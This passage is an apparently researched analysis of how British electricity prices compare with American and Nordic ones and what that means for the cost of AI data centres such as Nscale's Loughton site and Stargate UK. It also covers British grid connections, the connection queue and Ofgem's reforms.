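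ONS attributes the transatlantic gap to gas prices. The United States produces more gas than it can use or export, so American power stations buy it for much less than European ones. At $4 per million British thermal units, a plausible American price in 2025, gas costs about £10 per MWh of heat, or £21 per MWh of electricity at the 50 percent efficiency assumed earlier. British generators paid 3.1p per kilowatt-hour for gas in the second quarter of 2025, according to DESNZ, which comes to £62 per MWh of electricity at the same efficiency. Unlike plants in Texas, British plants also pay for their carbon emissions, and Turver puts that cost at almost a third of the wholesale price.

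Britain's gas prices are middling by European standards but very high by North American ones, which complicates the case that Net Zero Watch and Turver make from them. Britain had the eleventh lowest industrial gas price of 24 countries in DESNZ's table for 2024, but most of those countries are European. In Turver's own figures, Canadian industrial gas costs about a sixth of the British price.

Gas explains less of the gap than ONS implies, at least before the war on Iran. Wholesale electricity in the European Union averaged about $95 per MWh in 2025, roughly twice the American price, according to the IEA's *Affordability and competitiveness take centre stage*. That is £72, about the same as the British wholesale price, so the American price must have been about £36. Subtracting the wholesale price from what a 50 MW user paid leaves about £15 per MWh of other costs in America and about £110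 in Britain.

The split is rough, because many American utilities generate their own power and do not charge customers a market price for it. But it suggests that wholesale energy accounted for less than a third of the £133 gap, and British network charges, levies and taxes for the rest. If American wholesale prices had stayed where they were, the war would have raised the wholesale share to about half by August 2026.

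The United States also has no single national electricity price. Texas runs its own grid, which has little connection to the rest of the country and a lot of gas, wind and solar power. Virginia belongs to a market that covers all or part of 13 states, but a regulated utility serves most of its customers at rates that state officials approve. The average industrial price in 2024 was 6.61 cents per kWh in Washington, which has large hydroelectric dams, and 21.53 cents in California. In Hawaii it was 34.13 cents, or £267 per MWh, almost exactly the British price. Because a company can choose which state to build in, its real alternative to Britain is the cheaper half of America.

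### American prices are rising

The average American industrial price reached 8.65 cents in October 2025, 6.6 percent more than a year earlier, according to YCharts' *US Electric Utility Industrial Retail Price*. In Texas it rose 7.1 percent to 6.67 cents in the year to December. Over roughly the same period the average business price in Britain fell 6.2 percent, so the gap was narrowing when the war began.

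Electricity prices rose faster than the national average in the states that built the most data centers. Jaffe (2026), who writes about energy for the training company EUCI, reports that the average American price for all customers, including households, rose 9 percent in the year to February 2026, to 14.6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Prices rose 26.3 percent in Virginia and 21.9 percent in Ohio. Jaffe attributes the increases to investment, gas prices and growing demand, and says utilities entered 2026 with requests for another $14 billion in increases pending before regulators.

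If Virginia's commercial price rose by the same 26.3 percent from its 2024 level, it would be about 11 cents per kWh, or £83 per MWh. The British price for very large users would then be 2.6 times as high. That ratio is probably too low, because Jaffe's figures compare a single winter month with the same month a year earlier, and household bills may have risen more than those of data centers. But Virginia has lost some of its advantage, partly because its low prices attracted so many data centers.

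Trapnell (2026) adds in a Newsweek analysis, *Energy Costs Are Rising*, that industrial rates in some states now rival European ones, while energy-producing states in the South and the interior West generally remain among the cheapest.

### Why Nordic electricity is cheap

Norway gets about nine-tenths of its electricity from hydropower. Sweden uses hydropower, nuclear and wind, and Finland uses nuclear, wind and a smaller amount of hydropower. Gas plants rarely set the price directly in any of the three countries.

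Hydropower costs almost nothing to produce, but it is not free to buy, because reservoir operators can choose when to use their water. An operator that expects power to sell for €60 per MWh in February has no reason to accept less than about €60 in November for water it could store until then. If cables are likely to carry the power south to Germany or Britain in February, the price the operator expects depends partly on the price of gas there. Expensive gas can therefore raise Norwegian electricity prices even if Norway burns almost none of it.

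Prices differ across the Nordic market when the power lines fill up. The market is divided into price zones, with five in Norway, four in Sweden and one covering Finland. Northern Norway and northern Sweden have large rivers, many wind farms and few people. When the lines to the south are full, producers there can't send their surplus south. An operator whose reservoir is close to overflowing will accept almost any price, so the price in the north falls while buyers in the south keep paying something closer to the continental price. In 2024, wholesale power in the far north of Sweden cost about half as much as in the far south.

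Narvik, where Nscale has its Norwegian campus, is in Norway's northernmost zone. A data center there should pay well below the Norwegian average, and quite possibly below the Finnish price in the table. The ratio for Narvik, the most relevant Nordic site, could then be higher than Finland's 3.2, but any specific figure would be falsely precise without a delivered price for a large user there.

Britain has a single wholesale price, so a data center near Scottish wind farms pays the same for energy as one in London. Robinson and Asthana Gibson recommend prices that vary by location, partly to draw data centers away from the crowded southeast of England.

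Nordic electricity prices are low but not stable. Swedish and Finnish business prices rose by more than 18 percent in the year to the first half of 2026, while the European Union average fell by 5.4 percent, to €0.18 per kWh. Finland and Sweden were still the two cheapest countries named in the Brussels Times' report.

### Nordic taxes on data centers

All three countries once taxed the electricity of large data centers at the very low rate they give factories, to attract them. Sweden ended this in July 2023. A Swedish data center now pays the ordinary energy tax, about 36 öre per kWh in 2026 (roughly £30 per MWh), up from less than £1 per MWh. The increase is enough to cancel much of the saving from building in the north of the country instead of the south.

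Finland's government decided in 2025 to move data centers to its ordinary rate as well. The change, planned for July 2026, is an increase of about 2.2 cents per kWh, or £19 per MWh. The Finnish price in the table is for the months before that date. Norway kept a reduced rate for large data centers but in 2023 withdrew it from those that mine cryptocurrency.

The changes follow the same logic. A government with cheap power and many developers waiting does not need to subsidize data centers, which employ few people for the electricity they use. Because of the changes, older comparisons between Britain and Sweden overstate what a developer would save in Sweden today. A tax of £30 is almost four times the Climate Change Levy, although Britain's other policy costs more than offset the difference.

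### Does the gap survive closer inspection?

The most serious objection to all these comparisons is that data centers do not pay average prices. Their operators often sign contracts that fix the price of energy for ten years or more, and they are large enough to bargain. Larger customers do seem to pay less in America, where the 50 MW customer in Brubaker's survey paid 22 percent less than the average industrial user in the same month. The lowest rate in the survey, from Kentucky Utilities, was $46.50 per MWh, or about £35.

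In Britain, however, a good contract with a wind farm or a supplier can protect a buyer from another gas crisis, but it normally fixes only the wholesale part of the bill. The buyer still pays for transmission, balancing, policy costs and the Climate Change Levy if the electricity travels over the public grid. These charges total about £110 per MWh for a 50 MW site, so a British data center would pay more than twice the full American price even if its wholesale energy were free.

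Annual averages are a smaller problem. Electricity prices change from hour to hour, and most businesses use more in the daytime, when power tends to cost more. If power costs £100 per MWh for twelve hours of the day and £60 for the other twelve, a factory that uses two-thirds of its electricity in the expensive hours pays £87 on average, while a data center that runs evenly pays £80. Published averages therefore slightly overstate what a data center pays, but they do so in every country, so the ratios between countries' prices barely change.

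Buyers in Nordic markets can also save money if they can wait for cheap hours. The IEA reports that wholesale prices were below zero for 8 percent of hours in Finland and 7 percent in Sweden in 2024. The number of such hours then fell by about 40 percent in Finland and almost 30 percent in Sweden, to roughly 5 percent of hours in each. For a data center that runs all the time, these hours lower the average price it pays. It could lower that average further by running only when power is cheap, but its expensive chips would sit idle the rest of the time.

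Refunds matter more to steelworks than to data centers. ONS cites research by the energy regulator Ofgem, which found that other European countries give large, steady users discounts of up to 90 percent on network costs, and that Britain offers less generous relief from policy costs than Germany, France and the Netherlands. Surveys of bills may not include relief that a government pays as a separate rebate, so the true gap in electricity costs between British and continental heavy industry could be wider than the statistics show. Data centers mostly fall outside these schemes, though a discount on network costs for steady demand would suit them well if a country extended it to them.

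Price comparisons depend on the type of user. IEA figures show that energy-intensive industries in the European Union paid a little over twice the American price for electricity in 2025. Trapnell says users in this group consume more than 150,000 MWh a year. *Cost of doing business*, by the employers' group CBI, reports that medium-sized British businesses pay around double the European Union median. Because the two ratios cover different types of user, multiplying them is not a valid way to compare British and American prices. The result, more than four times the American price, matches the usual figure only by coincidence.

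Exchange rates add some noise to the comparison. If the pound falls by 10 percent against the dollar and nothing else changes, every ratio of British to American prices falls by 10 percent.

Defensible estimates put British electricity prices at 3.3 to 4.2 times the American average. The lowest estimate divides the official price for very large British users in early 2026, £219, by the average American industrial price in October 2025, which is £66 at $1.32 to the pound. The highest uses the IEA's British price for 2024, and the best match by size, for a 50 MW customer, gives 3.6. British prices are 4.0 to 4.9 times those in Texas and 2.6 to 3.9 times those in Virginia, depending on how much of the recent increase Virginia's data centers have to pay. They are about 3.2 times Finnish prices and 2.4 times Swedish prices, but these ratios are less certain because the Nordic prices are for small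 businesses.

These ratios mostly use British prices from before the war affected bills. At the wholesale price of August 2026, a 50 MW site in Britain would pay about £243 per MWh, or 4.7 times the American survey average of the previous October. American prices have probably risen since then, so 4.7 is likely too high. Before the war, OpenAI or Nscale could have seen that electricity in Britain cost about £130 per MWh more than at the average American utility in the survey, and nearly £150 more than at Entergy Texas.

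## How much the electricity price matters to the cost of AI computing

At the prices above, running 8,000 Nvidia chips in Britain would cost about 14 percent more than running them in the United States. Electricity costs 3.6 times as much in Britain, but the chips cost about the same everywhere and account for most of the total. A 14 percent difference should matter to a company that can choose freely between countries, but it is too small to make AI computing unaffordable in Britain. Less discussed assumptions, such as how long the chips last, can change the total by more.

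### How much electricity the chips would use

At Loughton's ratio of 2.17 kilowatts per chip, the first 8,000 chips need 17.4 MW and all 31,000 need 67 MW. Running at full power all year (8,760 hours), the first 8,000 would use about 152,000 MWh and all 31,000 would use about 589,000 MWh.

Nscale does not say whether the 50 MW it planned for Loughton includes cooling, but it probably doesn't. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, has calculated that for every watt the GPUs draw in a large AI data center, the rest of the server draws another 0.53 watts. Network switches and other computing equipment add 14 percent to the server total, and cooling and electrical losses add 40 percent to the combined total at peak.

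The Loughton GPUs are from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. S&P Global says a chip from the next generation, Rubin, draws up to 2.3 kilowatts, roughly double a Blackwell chip, which implies about 1.15 kilowatts for Blackwell. Applying Epoch AI's multipliers gives 2.0 kilowatts per chip without cooling and 2.8 with it. Loughton's 2.17 kilowatts per chip is much closer to the figure without cooling. The version of Blackwell planned for Loughton also uses more power than the original, which makes it even less likely that the 50 MW left room for cooling.

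Cooling raises the peak demand of 8,000 chips from 17.4 MW to about 24 MW. Computer Weekly reports about 35 MW of data center capacity at Cobalt Park today. If all of that were available, it would be enough for 8,000 chips with cooling, but not for 31,000 chips, even before counting cooling.

Cooling adds less to the yearly total than to the peak. In its model of data center costs, Epoch AI puts the average overhead at 14 percent and assumes that the computers draw 71 percent of their maximum power over the year. On those assumptions, 8,000 chips and their cooling would use 123,000 MWh a year, or 173,000 MWh if the chips ran at full load. The calculation below uses 152,000 MWh, which is near the middle of that range and corresponds to 88 percent load. The earlier example of a 17 MW site had a lower figure, 119,000 MWh, because it treated 17 MW as the maximum for the whole building.

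At £184 per MWh, the estimate for a large British site before the war raised prices, 152,000 MWh costs £28 million. At the American survey price of £51 per MWh, it costs a little under £8 million, so the yearly gap is about £20 million. The gap is £16 million with Finland and £12 million with Sweden. For 31,000 chips, the yearly gap is £78 million with the United States, £62 million with Finland and £47 million with Sweden.

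The Nordic gaps are probably too small, because they use small-business prices. In Narvik the gap could be as large as the American one.

### What everything else costs

The Information, an American technology publication, reported in 2026 that setting up a gigawatt of Nvidia-powered servers costs more than $50 billion, or $50 million per MW. An investor newsletter, Groww's *Everything that is built around the chips*, estimates that the building and its power and cooling systems cost about $11.3 million per MW in 2026. If the $50 million includes these, about $39 million is left for chips, servers and networking, or $84,000 for each installed GPU. If it doesn't, AI computing costs more than this model assumes, and electricity is a smaller share of the cost.

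Nscale's own projects suggest that these figures are about right. For a site in North Carolina with up to 40 MW of capacity, Nscale arranged a loan of up to $1.2 billion to refit the site and buy GPUs and networking equipment. That is $30 million per MW in debt alone, and lenders rarely finance the full cost. Data Centre Review's *Nscale reportedly targeting $3bn US IPO* gives the planned cost of Loughton as £2 billion. If that sum covers the first 50 MW and the chips in it, Loughton would cost £40 million (about $53 million) per MW.

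The financing for Narvik looks very different, at only about $7 million per MW. Nscale borrowed $790 million for a 108 MW data center there, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Nscale’s US$790 Million Norway Data Center Financing* (2026). The loan most likely pays for the building and not the GPUs. If so, the amount fits Groww's estimate well.

At $50 million per MW, the equipment and building for 8,000 chips cost $868 million, or £658 million at $1.32 to the pound. About £509 million of that is for chips, servers and networking, and £149 million is for the building.

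To compare these sums with a yearly electricity bill, we have to spread them over the equipment's useful life and add the cost of finance. If Nscale borrows £100 at 6.4 percent interest to buy chips that last five years, and repays the loan in five equal yearly installments, each installment is £24. This matches the factor of 0.24 that Epoch AI applies to servers and networking. Epoch AI uses 0.13 for buildings, which last longer. With these factors, the yearly cost is £122 million for the chips and their servers and £19 million for the building.

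| Yearly cost of 8,000 GPUs (£ million) | Britain | United States | Finland | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | 122 | 122 | 122 | 122 |
| Building, power and cooling systems | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Electricity | 28 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| **Total** | **169** | **149** | **153** | **157** |
| Electricity as a share of the total | 17% | 5% | 8% | 10% |
| How much more Britain costs | – | 14% | 11% | 8% |

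The table leaves out staff, maintenance, land and property taxes. Including them would reduce electricity's share a little further. The table also uses the same construction and finance costs for every country. Nscale is a young company with a lot of debt, so it probably pays more interest than the large technology companies that Epoch AI based its factors on. Higher interest would add to the cost of the chips without changing the electricity bill.

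### What would make electricity decisive

None of these inputs is certain, so the next table changes them one at a time. "Chips" includes servers and networking.

| Change to the assumptions | Extra British electricity cost (£ million a year) | British total compared with American |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | +14% |
| Chips at 71 percent load, with cooling | 16 | +11% |
| Chips at full load, with cooling | 23 | +15% |
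| Chips cost 50 percent more | 20 | +10% |
| Chips cost $17 million per MW instead of $39 million | 20 | +25% |
| Chips last three years | 20 | +9% |
| Chips last seven years | 20 | +17% |
| British electricity at the August 2026 price (£243) | 29 | +20% |
| American site in Texas, at £38 | 22 | +15% |

The largest increase comes from Groww, which says that the building makes up about 40 percent of construction costs and the chips and servers about 60 percent. Combined with Groww's price for the building, that split implies only $17 million per MW for chips. That figure is hard to reconcile with Nscale's North Carolina loan, so 25 percent is best treated as an upper limit for this row.

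At full load with cooling, the site would pass the 163,880 MWh threshold at which Britain's fixed transmission charge jumps. That would add almost £5 million to the yearly bill, an increase the table leaves out. An operator could avoid it by running the chips slightly less.

The energy argument is strongest if the chips are cheap, last seven years and run at full load, British electricity stays at its August price, and the alternative is Texas. Computing in Britain would then cost about 50% more than in Texas. Even in this unlikely case, the chips and the building would make up most of the British cost.

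On the original assumptions, British computing would cost twice as much as American computing only if British electricity reached about £1,030 per MWh, more than five times its price before the war.

Other costs can easily create a gap as large as the electricity gap with America, which is about £20 million a year. If the chips lasted four years instead of five, their yearly cost would rise by £26 million. If Nscale had to pay 12 percent interest on them instead of 6.4 percent, that cost would rise by about £20 million. Cutting the British electricity price by £10 per MWh would save only £1.5 million, or 0.9 percent of the total.

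The electricity price could still decide whether a British project went ahead, but only if the computing is worth between £149 million and £169 million a year to a customer. Within that narrow range, it is worth buying at the American price but not at the British one. Below the range it loses money in both countries, and above it, it makes money in both.

Choosing where to build is a different decision, because a company that expects a profit in both countries will still prefer the larger profit. The chips cost £122 million a year in either country, so they don't affect the choice, but the difference in electricity costs does. Over five years, that difference is about £100 million for 8,000 chips and almost £400 million for 31,000. Electricity can therefore be a small share of the total cost and still be the main reason to choose one country over another.

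### Why researchers and operators seem to disagree

Epoch AI's researchers treat electricity as a minor cost. In their model, an American data center with a gigawatt of computing equipment costs $8.5 million per MW a year, including staff, maintenance and taxes. With electricity at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the model's inputs imply a power bill of about $0.59 million per MW, or 7 percent of the total. At the British price of £184 per MWh, the bill would be $1.72 million and the total would rise by 13 percent. That is close to the 14 percent above, but the two calculations are not fully independent because both use Epoch AI's finance factors.

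Ostrovsky (2026), in the Epoch AI guide *What you need to know about AI energy use*, concludes that a company willing to pay for the chips will probably be able to pay for the power. The guide is about whether America can generate enough electricity, so it does not cover whether a company would pay British electricity prices when it could pay American ones.

Some outside estimates put electricity's share much higher. *AI Electricity use* (2026), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, assumes that electricity makes up 25 percent of the roughly $8 billion OpenAI spends on answering queries and costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. In the model above, electricity at that price would be 7 or 8 percent of the total. The post argues that today's AI services need little electricity, so a high share was a cautious assumption for that argument, but it would be a poor guide to what OpenAI pays.

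Nscale's forecasts give a rough upper limit on power's share of revenue. In September, The Next Web reported that the company was telling investors it could reach annual revenue of about $18.1 billion and adjusted earnings of about $13.6 billion. Adjusted earnings usually exclude depreciation and interest, so all of Nscale's running costs, including power, would equal about a quarter of revenue. These figures are illustrative, because the company made about $33 million in 2025.

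Representatives of the British data center industry describe the price of electricity as decisive. Two of them gave evidence in June to the House of Commons Environmental Audit Committee for *Risks and opportunities to the sustainability of data centres in the UK* (2026). Matt Evans of techUK, a trade association, said that running a 100 MW data center was about four times as expensive in Britain as in the United States. Dawn Childs, a director of Pure Data Centres Group, put the difference at £250 million a year. She said that customers wanted Pure to build in the Nordic countries instead, and that nobody would build large AI data centers in Britain because power was too expensive.

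Evans's ratio is about right if "running" means buying electricity. If it includes paying for the chips, it is far too high.

Childs's figure is too high in either case. A 100 MW data center at full load uses 876,000 MWh a year, so a difference of £250 million would be £285 per MWh, more than the entire British price. Even if the 100 MW covers only the computers, and cooling is extra, the gap with America is about £133 million at prewar prices and £192 million at the August price. Perhaps Childs meant the whole British bill, which is almost exactly £250 million at 25p per kilowatt-hour with cooling.

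Evans also told the committee that supplying all the data centers in the connection queue, which would draw 50 to 75 gigawatts, would cost about £75 billion a year at 80 percent load. That implies a price between £143 per MWh (at 75 gigawatts) and £214 per MWh (at 50 gigawatts), which is consistent with the model.

Much of the disagreement comes from who buys the chips. A developer such as Pure builds a data centre and rents space in it to technology companies, but it rarely owns the computers inside. Without the chips, the British total in the first table falls to £47 million and the American one to £27 million. The British site then costs 75 percent more, and electricity is by far its largest cost. So an operator like Childs can honestly call electricity decisive, while Epoch AI's researchers, who count the chips, call it a small part of the total.

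OpenAI's rent would have covered the chips as well as the building, so the lower premium of about 14 percent applies to Stargate UK.

### Who pays when the price of electricity rises

Nscale would have paid the power bill, but the lease would have determined who bore the cost. Companies that rent out computing capacity generally handle power costs in one of three ways.

Under a pass-through clause, the customer pays a fixed rent for the equipment plus the actual cost of the electricity. In the British example, the chips and building cost £2.02 per GPU for each hour, and the electricity costs 40p. When the August wholesale price raises the electricity cost to 53p, the customer pays the extra 13p, which comes to £9 million a year for 8,000 chips.

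With a **fixed price**, the customer pays an agreed sum, say £2.66 an hour, whatever electricity costs. That gives Nscale a profit of about £17 million a year at the prewar electricity price, and the same rise in wholesale costs would wipe out more than half of it. Landlords who offer fixed prices therefore tend to buy power in advance or charge more from the start to cover the risk.

A **capped or shared price** is a compromise. For example, Nscale might absorb the first £20 per MWh of an increase and pass the rest on to OpenAI. If the price rose by £59 per MWh, Nscale would pay about £3 million of the extra cost and OpenAI about £6 million.

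Little has been published about whether Nscale passes its electricity savings on to customers. *Nscale Turns Power into Margin*, by the private-company research firm Sacra, says that most companies renting out GPUs pass their electricity and property costs on to customers. It argues that Nscale controls more of its own sites and can keep more of the savings as profit. Nscale said in February 2026 that its data centers used some of the cheapest renewable energy in the world and that it passed the savings on to customers. Both descriptions fit the company's Norwegian sites better than its British ones, where there would have been few savings to pass on.

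OpenAI had not signed anything, so it could still have asked for either type of lease. A fixed price would have protected it only from later surprises, such as the war, because Nscale would have added the expected high cost of British power to the rent. With a pass-through clause, OpenAI would receive a government discount automatically, but with a fixed price, Nscale could keep the discount until the next negotiation.

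Competition limits how much of its electricity cost a data-centre landlord can pass on to customers. If a customer can send its work to Texas, Nscale cannot charge much more in Britain than landlords charge in Texas, so it has to accept a lower profit or not build the site. If the work has to stay in Britain, every rival landlord pays similar electricity prices, so the customer has to cover the cost.

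### Which work could move abroad

Training a model is the easiest work to move because nobody is waiting for an answer during a run, which can take weeks or months. Developers could also divide a run between distant sites. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the group's researchers have sketched a run that would draw 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but they expect companies to build bigger single sites first.

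Evans told the committee that nobody trains large frontier models in Britain, because of energy costs and copyright law, and that this was unlikely to change. Cheaper electricity might attract some training, but OpenAI never presented Stargate UK as a site for training models.

Inference, the work of answering users' requests, is also fairly easy to move. The main objection is latency, the delay while data travels between the user and the computer. Light travels through fiber-optic cable at about 200,000 kilometers per second, and Narvik is about 2,100 kilometers from London, so a signal takes at least 21 milliseconds to get there and back. A round trip to Texas takes about 80 milliseconds. Real cables follow longer routes, but someone who waits several seconds for a chatbot to write an answer won't notice either delay.

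Some services need computers nearby. Live voice conversation gets awkward when delays add up, and some financial systems have to respond within milliseconds. Nscale distinguishes between large hubs in Norway and smaller urban sites for latency-sensitive work. Adam Eaton, who runs the British operator VIRTUS, told the Environmental Audit Committee's July hearing that most of its customers want to be close to their users, but that a growing share of demand, mainly from AI, can go to data centers far from the big cities.

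OpenAI intended Stargate UK mainly for work that has to be done in Britain. Evans gave the committee the example of the grid operator NESO, which runs the AI used in its control center from a British data center. Evans thought nobody would want to run it from abroad. Tone Langengen of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, said Britain could leave some inference to other countries but would need to keep some at home for national security and for public services such as the health service.

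For this work, the alternatives are another site in Britain or no project. Britain has a single wholesale price and the same policy costs everywhere, so moving to another British site would save little except on network charges. Expensive electricity could still deter customers by making the service cost more. If Britain had American electricity prices, the total in the first table would fall by 12 percent. A bank that legally has to keep its data in the country would probably not abandon a useful service over 12 percent, though a hospital on a tight budget might use less of it.

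British data centers may also attract fewer customers than the word "sovereign" suggests. Arka Chanda of the London School of Economics told the committee that many of the companies building AI models are American, and that putting their data centers in Britain does not solve all the problems this creates. A department worried about depending on an American supplier would still worry if OpenAI's models ran near Newcastle.

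The number of customers matters more to the project than the price of electricity. If sovereign work filled only 2,000 of the 8,000 chips, the other 6,000 would still cost £106 million a year even when switched off, mostly for the hardware. That is more than five times the difference in electricity costs between Britain and America. OpenAI could use the spare chips for ordinary ChatGPT requests, but it could also handle those requests in America, where the electricity for 6,000 chips would cost about £15 million a year less. Energy prices therefore weaken the case for Stargate UK mainly to the extent that it was not a sovereign project.

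OpenAI could also delay the work, and the arrival of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips gave it a reason to do so that had little to do with British electricity. Nvidia claims that Rubin does ten times as much work per watt as Blackwell, according to S&P Global. In April, Microsoft agreed to rent Rubin chips at Narvik, Bloomberg Law reported. Even if Rubin delivers only a fraction of the improvement Nvidia claims, a customer that waited could get much more computing from the same electricity.

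## Grid connections and the wait for power

A company willing to pay British electricity prices may still have to wait years for power. In October 2026, Microsoft gave up its place at Nscale's Loughton site after the local network company warned that enough power might not arrive until the 2030s. Stargate UK probably did not face that problem with its first 8,000 chips, because Cobalt Park already had a working supply. The full 31,000 chips would have needed far more power than the existing data center could provide.

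A discount on electricity does not shorten "time to power", the industry's term for the time between deciding to build a data center and having enough electricity to run it.

### How a data center joins the grid

In England and Wales, National Grid owns the transmission network, and regional distribution companies, such as UK Power Networks in and around London, own the local lines. NESO runs the transmission system and handles applications to join it. Ofgem, the regulator, approves the rules they all follow.

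A developer starts by applying to NESO or, for a site on a local network, to the regional company. The fee is low because it traditionally covers only engineering studies and administration, according to Ofgem's *Curate* (2026), a July consultation on data center connections. The regional company may also have to ask NESO whether the extra demand would overload the transmission lines that supply the local network. This check has no fixed size threshold. The need for it depends mainly on how much spare capacity the network has at that location, but more and more data centers need it because they are now so large.

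NESO or the regional company then makes an offer setting out where the site will connect, what has to be built first and when the power should arrive. The developer accepts by signing an agreement and providing security. This is a guarantee, often a bank's letter of credit, that the developer will cover what the network companies spend on its behalf if it pulls out.

Under the rules in force in July 2026, a data center on the transmission network generally had to guarantee the full cost of its connection at or soon after acceptance. Across 19 data center projects, Ofgem found a median guarantee of 7.9 percent of construction cost. For a 100 MW site built at Ofgem's average cost of £9.5 million per MW, that is about £75 million.

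This is hard to reconcile with Ofgem's statement that holding a place in the queue is "relatively inexpensive". The likely explanation is that a guarantee costs much less than the sum it guarantees. The developer pays its bank a fee for the letter of credit, and owes little if it leaves the queue before construction starts, because the network companies have not yet spent much.

Once a project has accepted a connection offer, it holds a place in the connection queue, and the network companies plan around it. Suppose a substation has 200 MW to spare. A land developer with no customer signs up for 150 MW in March, and a serious operator asks for 90 MW in June. Only 50 MW remains, so the operator has to wait for the network company to enlarge the substation, even if the land developer never builds anything.

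Engineers call this enlargement "reinforcement", and it causes most of the longest waits. At Uxbridge Moor, on the western edge of London, data centers have asked for about 1.8 GW of new capacity. National Grid's *Uxbridge Moor substation site* describes the project to supply them, which includes a new 400-kilovolt substation, underground cables and a link to the nearest overhead line. A single data center can do little to speed up such a project.

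The last step is energization, when the network company switches the connection on. The developer then gets its security back and starts paying the transmission, balancing and policy charges that make up much of a British electricity bill. It also pays for equipment that only its own site uses. The same charges spread most of the cost of reinforcing the wider transmission network across all users.

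### How long is the queue?

People quote several figures for the connection queue, and they measure different things.

| Figure | What it covers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 41 GW | All users with a contract to connect | November 2024 |
| 125 GW | The same | June 2025 |
| 50 GW | About 140 data centers that answered a voluntary survey | Survey launched November 2025 |
| 73 GW | About 315 data centers on both kinds of network | Published July 2026 |
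| 45 GW | Peak electricity demand in Great Britain | Winter 2025–26 |

The first two figures count contracted offers, though they are often described as requests, and they include offers held by factories, transport projects and plants that would make hydrogen. Nearly all the growth between them was on the transmission network, where contracts rose from 17 GW to 97 GW in seven months. Contracts on local networks rose only from 24 GW to 29 GW, according to Ofgem's *Demand Connections Reform* (February 2026).

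The 50 GW figure comes from a NESO survey of customers with transmission-level agreements. It drew 229 responses, about 140 of them for data centers. NESO then sent a compulsory request for information in March 2026, and the regional companies collected figures for their own networks. Ofgem's count of 73 GW includes this later evidence. It is 23 GW higher because the earlier survey missed data centers on local networks and those whose developers didn't reply.

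Comparing any of these figures with peak demand mainly shows that most of the queue can't be real. Data centers rarely draw their full contracted power, and the projects' connection dates are spread over many years, but 73 GW is still more than one and a half times the country's peak winter demand.

Projects above 100 MW account for 93 percent of the data center capacity in the queue, and 40 of them are for 500 MW or more. Stargate UK's first 8,000 chips would need roughly 24 MW with cooling, which would place them among the smallest projects in the queue.

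### How many of the projects are speculative?

Ofgem expects that many of the data centers in the queue will never connect, but it has not estimated how many. It calls projects "speculative" if they have no credible customer or their developer shows no sign of intending to finish them, and "non-viable" if they are unlikely to get planning permission or finance.

There are so many requests because land becomes much more valuable once it has planning permission and a grid connection. Some firms specialize in assembling such sites and selling them. A firm with ten sites may need to sell only one or two to make a good return, so it applies for connections at all ten. Larger companies also hold several places in the queue in case some fall through. Between May 2024 and August 2025, the owners of at least 9 GW of planned batteries in the transmission queue also changed their requests to ones for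 data centers.

The best evidence of serious intent is that developers of 71 data centers, totaling about 20 GW, told NESO they had made a final investment decision, meaning they had committed the money to build. If those reports are accurate, about 53 GW remains uncommitted. Some of those remaining projects are surely serious, since a sensible developer may wait to commit until it knows when it will get power.

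The 20 GW figure looks too high, and the capacity with firm financing is probably well below it. At £9.5 million per MW, construction would cost £190 billion, excluding chips. (In Ofgem's model, tenants pay £125 per kilowatt a month, which would cover a building but is far too little to cover the computers in it.) Ofgem cites a Bloomberg estimate that the four largest technology companies would spend about $650 billion on AI worldwide in 2026, including chips. Developers also answered the survey knowing that officials were considering how to remove weak projects, which gave them a strong reason to appear committed.

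### What the reforms have changed

Ofgem approved a major reform of the queue in 2025. Until then, projects largely kept their places in the order they applied. Under the new rules, a power station or battery gets a firm offer only if it is "ready", for example because it has rights to its land, and "needed" under the government's plan for clean power. Data centers and other users only have to be ready, because officials did not want to restrict economic growth. Ofgem now says this exemption unintentionally led to what looks like excessive growth in the queue.

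The 2025 reform made things worse for data centers in at least one respect. It is also incomplete, since users connecting to local networks were still outside the reformed process in July, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

In December 2025, the government and Ofgem gained powers to change connection rules and existing agreements more quickly. The powers last until December 2028, according to CMS's *Spring 2026 update on further Demand Connection Reform for Data Centres* (2026). In March 2026, the UK government consulted on letting strategic projects, including those in AI Growth Zones, connect to the grid ahead of others.

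In July Ofgem proposed two measures against speculative data centers. The first would require developers to guarantee a fee when they accept a connection offer, which they would lose if they cancelled. For projects of 40 MW or more, the fee would be £237,500 to £712,500 per MW, or about £24 million to £71 million for a 100 MW project. The second would set deadlines for developers to show that they have ordered electrical equipment with long delivery times, can raise the money and have a credible customer.

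The idea of requiring developers to have a customer had developed quickly. As late as June, Slaughter and May's *Market update on grid connections reform* reported on an Ofgem policy that would not require developers to prove this at the outset. According to the update, Ofgem had already rejected planning permission as an entry test, partly because permission can lapse before the connection offer arrives.

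A customer test designed to exclude land speculators could also exclude a well-funded company that has just lost its tenant. The test would be difficult for Nscale because Loughton has had no publicly announced customer since Microsoft left, and OpenAI had only agreed to explore renting capacity at Cobalt Park.

The fee is much higher than the foreign examples Ofgem considered. Texas set $50,000 per MW, or about £38,000, and Spain €40,000, or about £35,000. Ofgem warns that the comparison is imperfect because the schemes work differently. It also plans to consider separately cutting the existing security to an average of 0.2 percent of construction cost. If both the fee and the cut take effect, a typical 100 MW developer would guarantee between £26 million and £73 million in total, compared with about £75 million today. But a developer that cancelled would lose the fee even if the network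 companies had spent nothing.

The fee seems tolerable for a company that means to build, though the burden would be largest in regions where connections are slowest. In Ofgem's model of a 100 MW data center, the fee lowers the annual return from 14.7 percent to between 14.5 and 14.2 percent if the site connects in 2029. If the site has to wait until 2035, the higher fee lowers the return to 13 percent because the money is tied up for longer.

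None of this had changed the situation for data centers waiting for power in 2026. The consultation closed on 16 September, and Ofgem intended to decide later in the year. Even if the queue became much shorter, the substations would still need to be built, so the remaining projects could still wait for reinforcement.

### Loughton

Nscale planned to turn an old scaffolding warehouse in Loughton, on the edge of London, into what it called Britain's largest AI supercomputer. The site would open with 50 MW for computing and might grow to 90 MW. Microsoft was to use the first 23,040 chips for its Azure cloud service.

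Nscale delayed the opening of its Loughton site before problems with the grid became public. Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding* gave the opening date as the last quarter of 2026. Eastern Eye then reported a delay until early 2027 so that Nscale could install newer Nvidia chips, and said that the site's 50 MW was 50% more than originally proposed. Loughton Town Council wanted proof that the site would not raise residents' bills.

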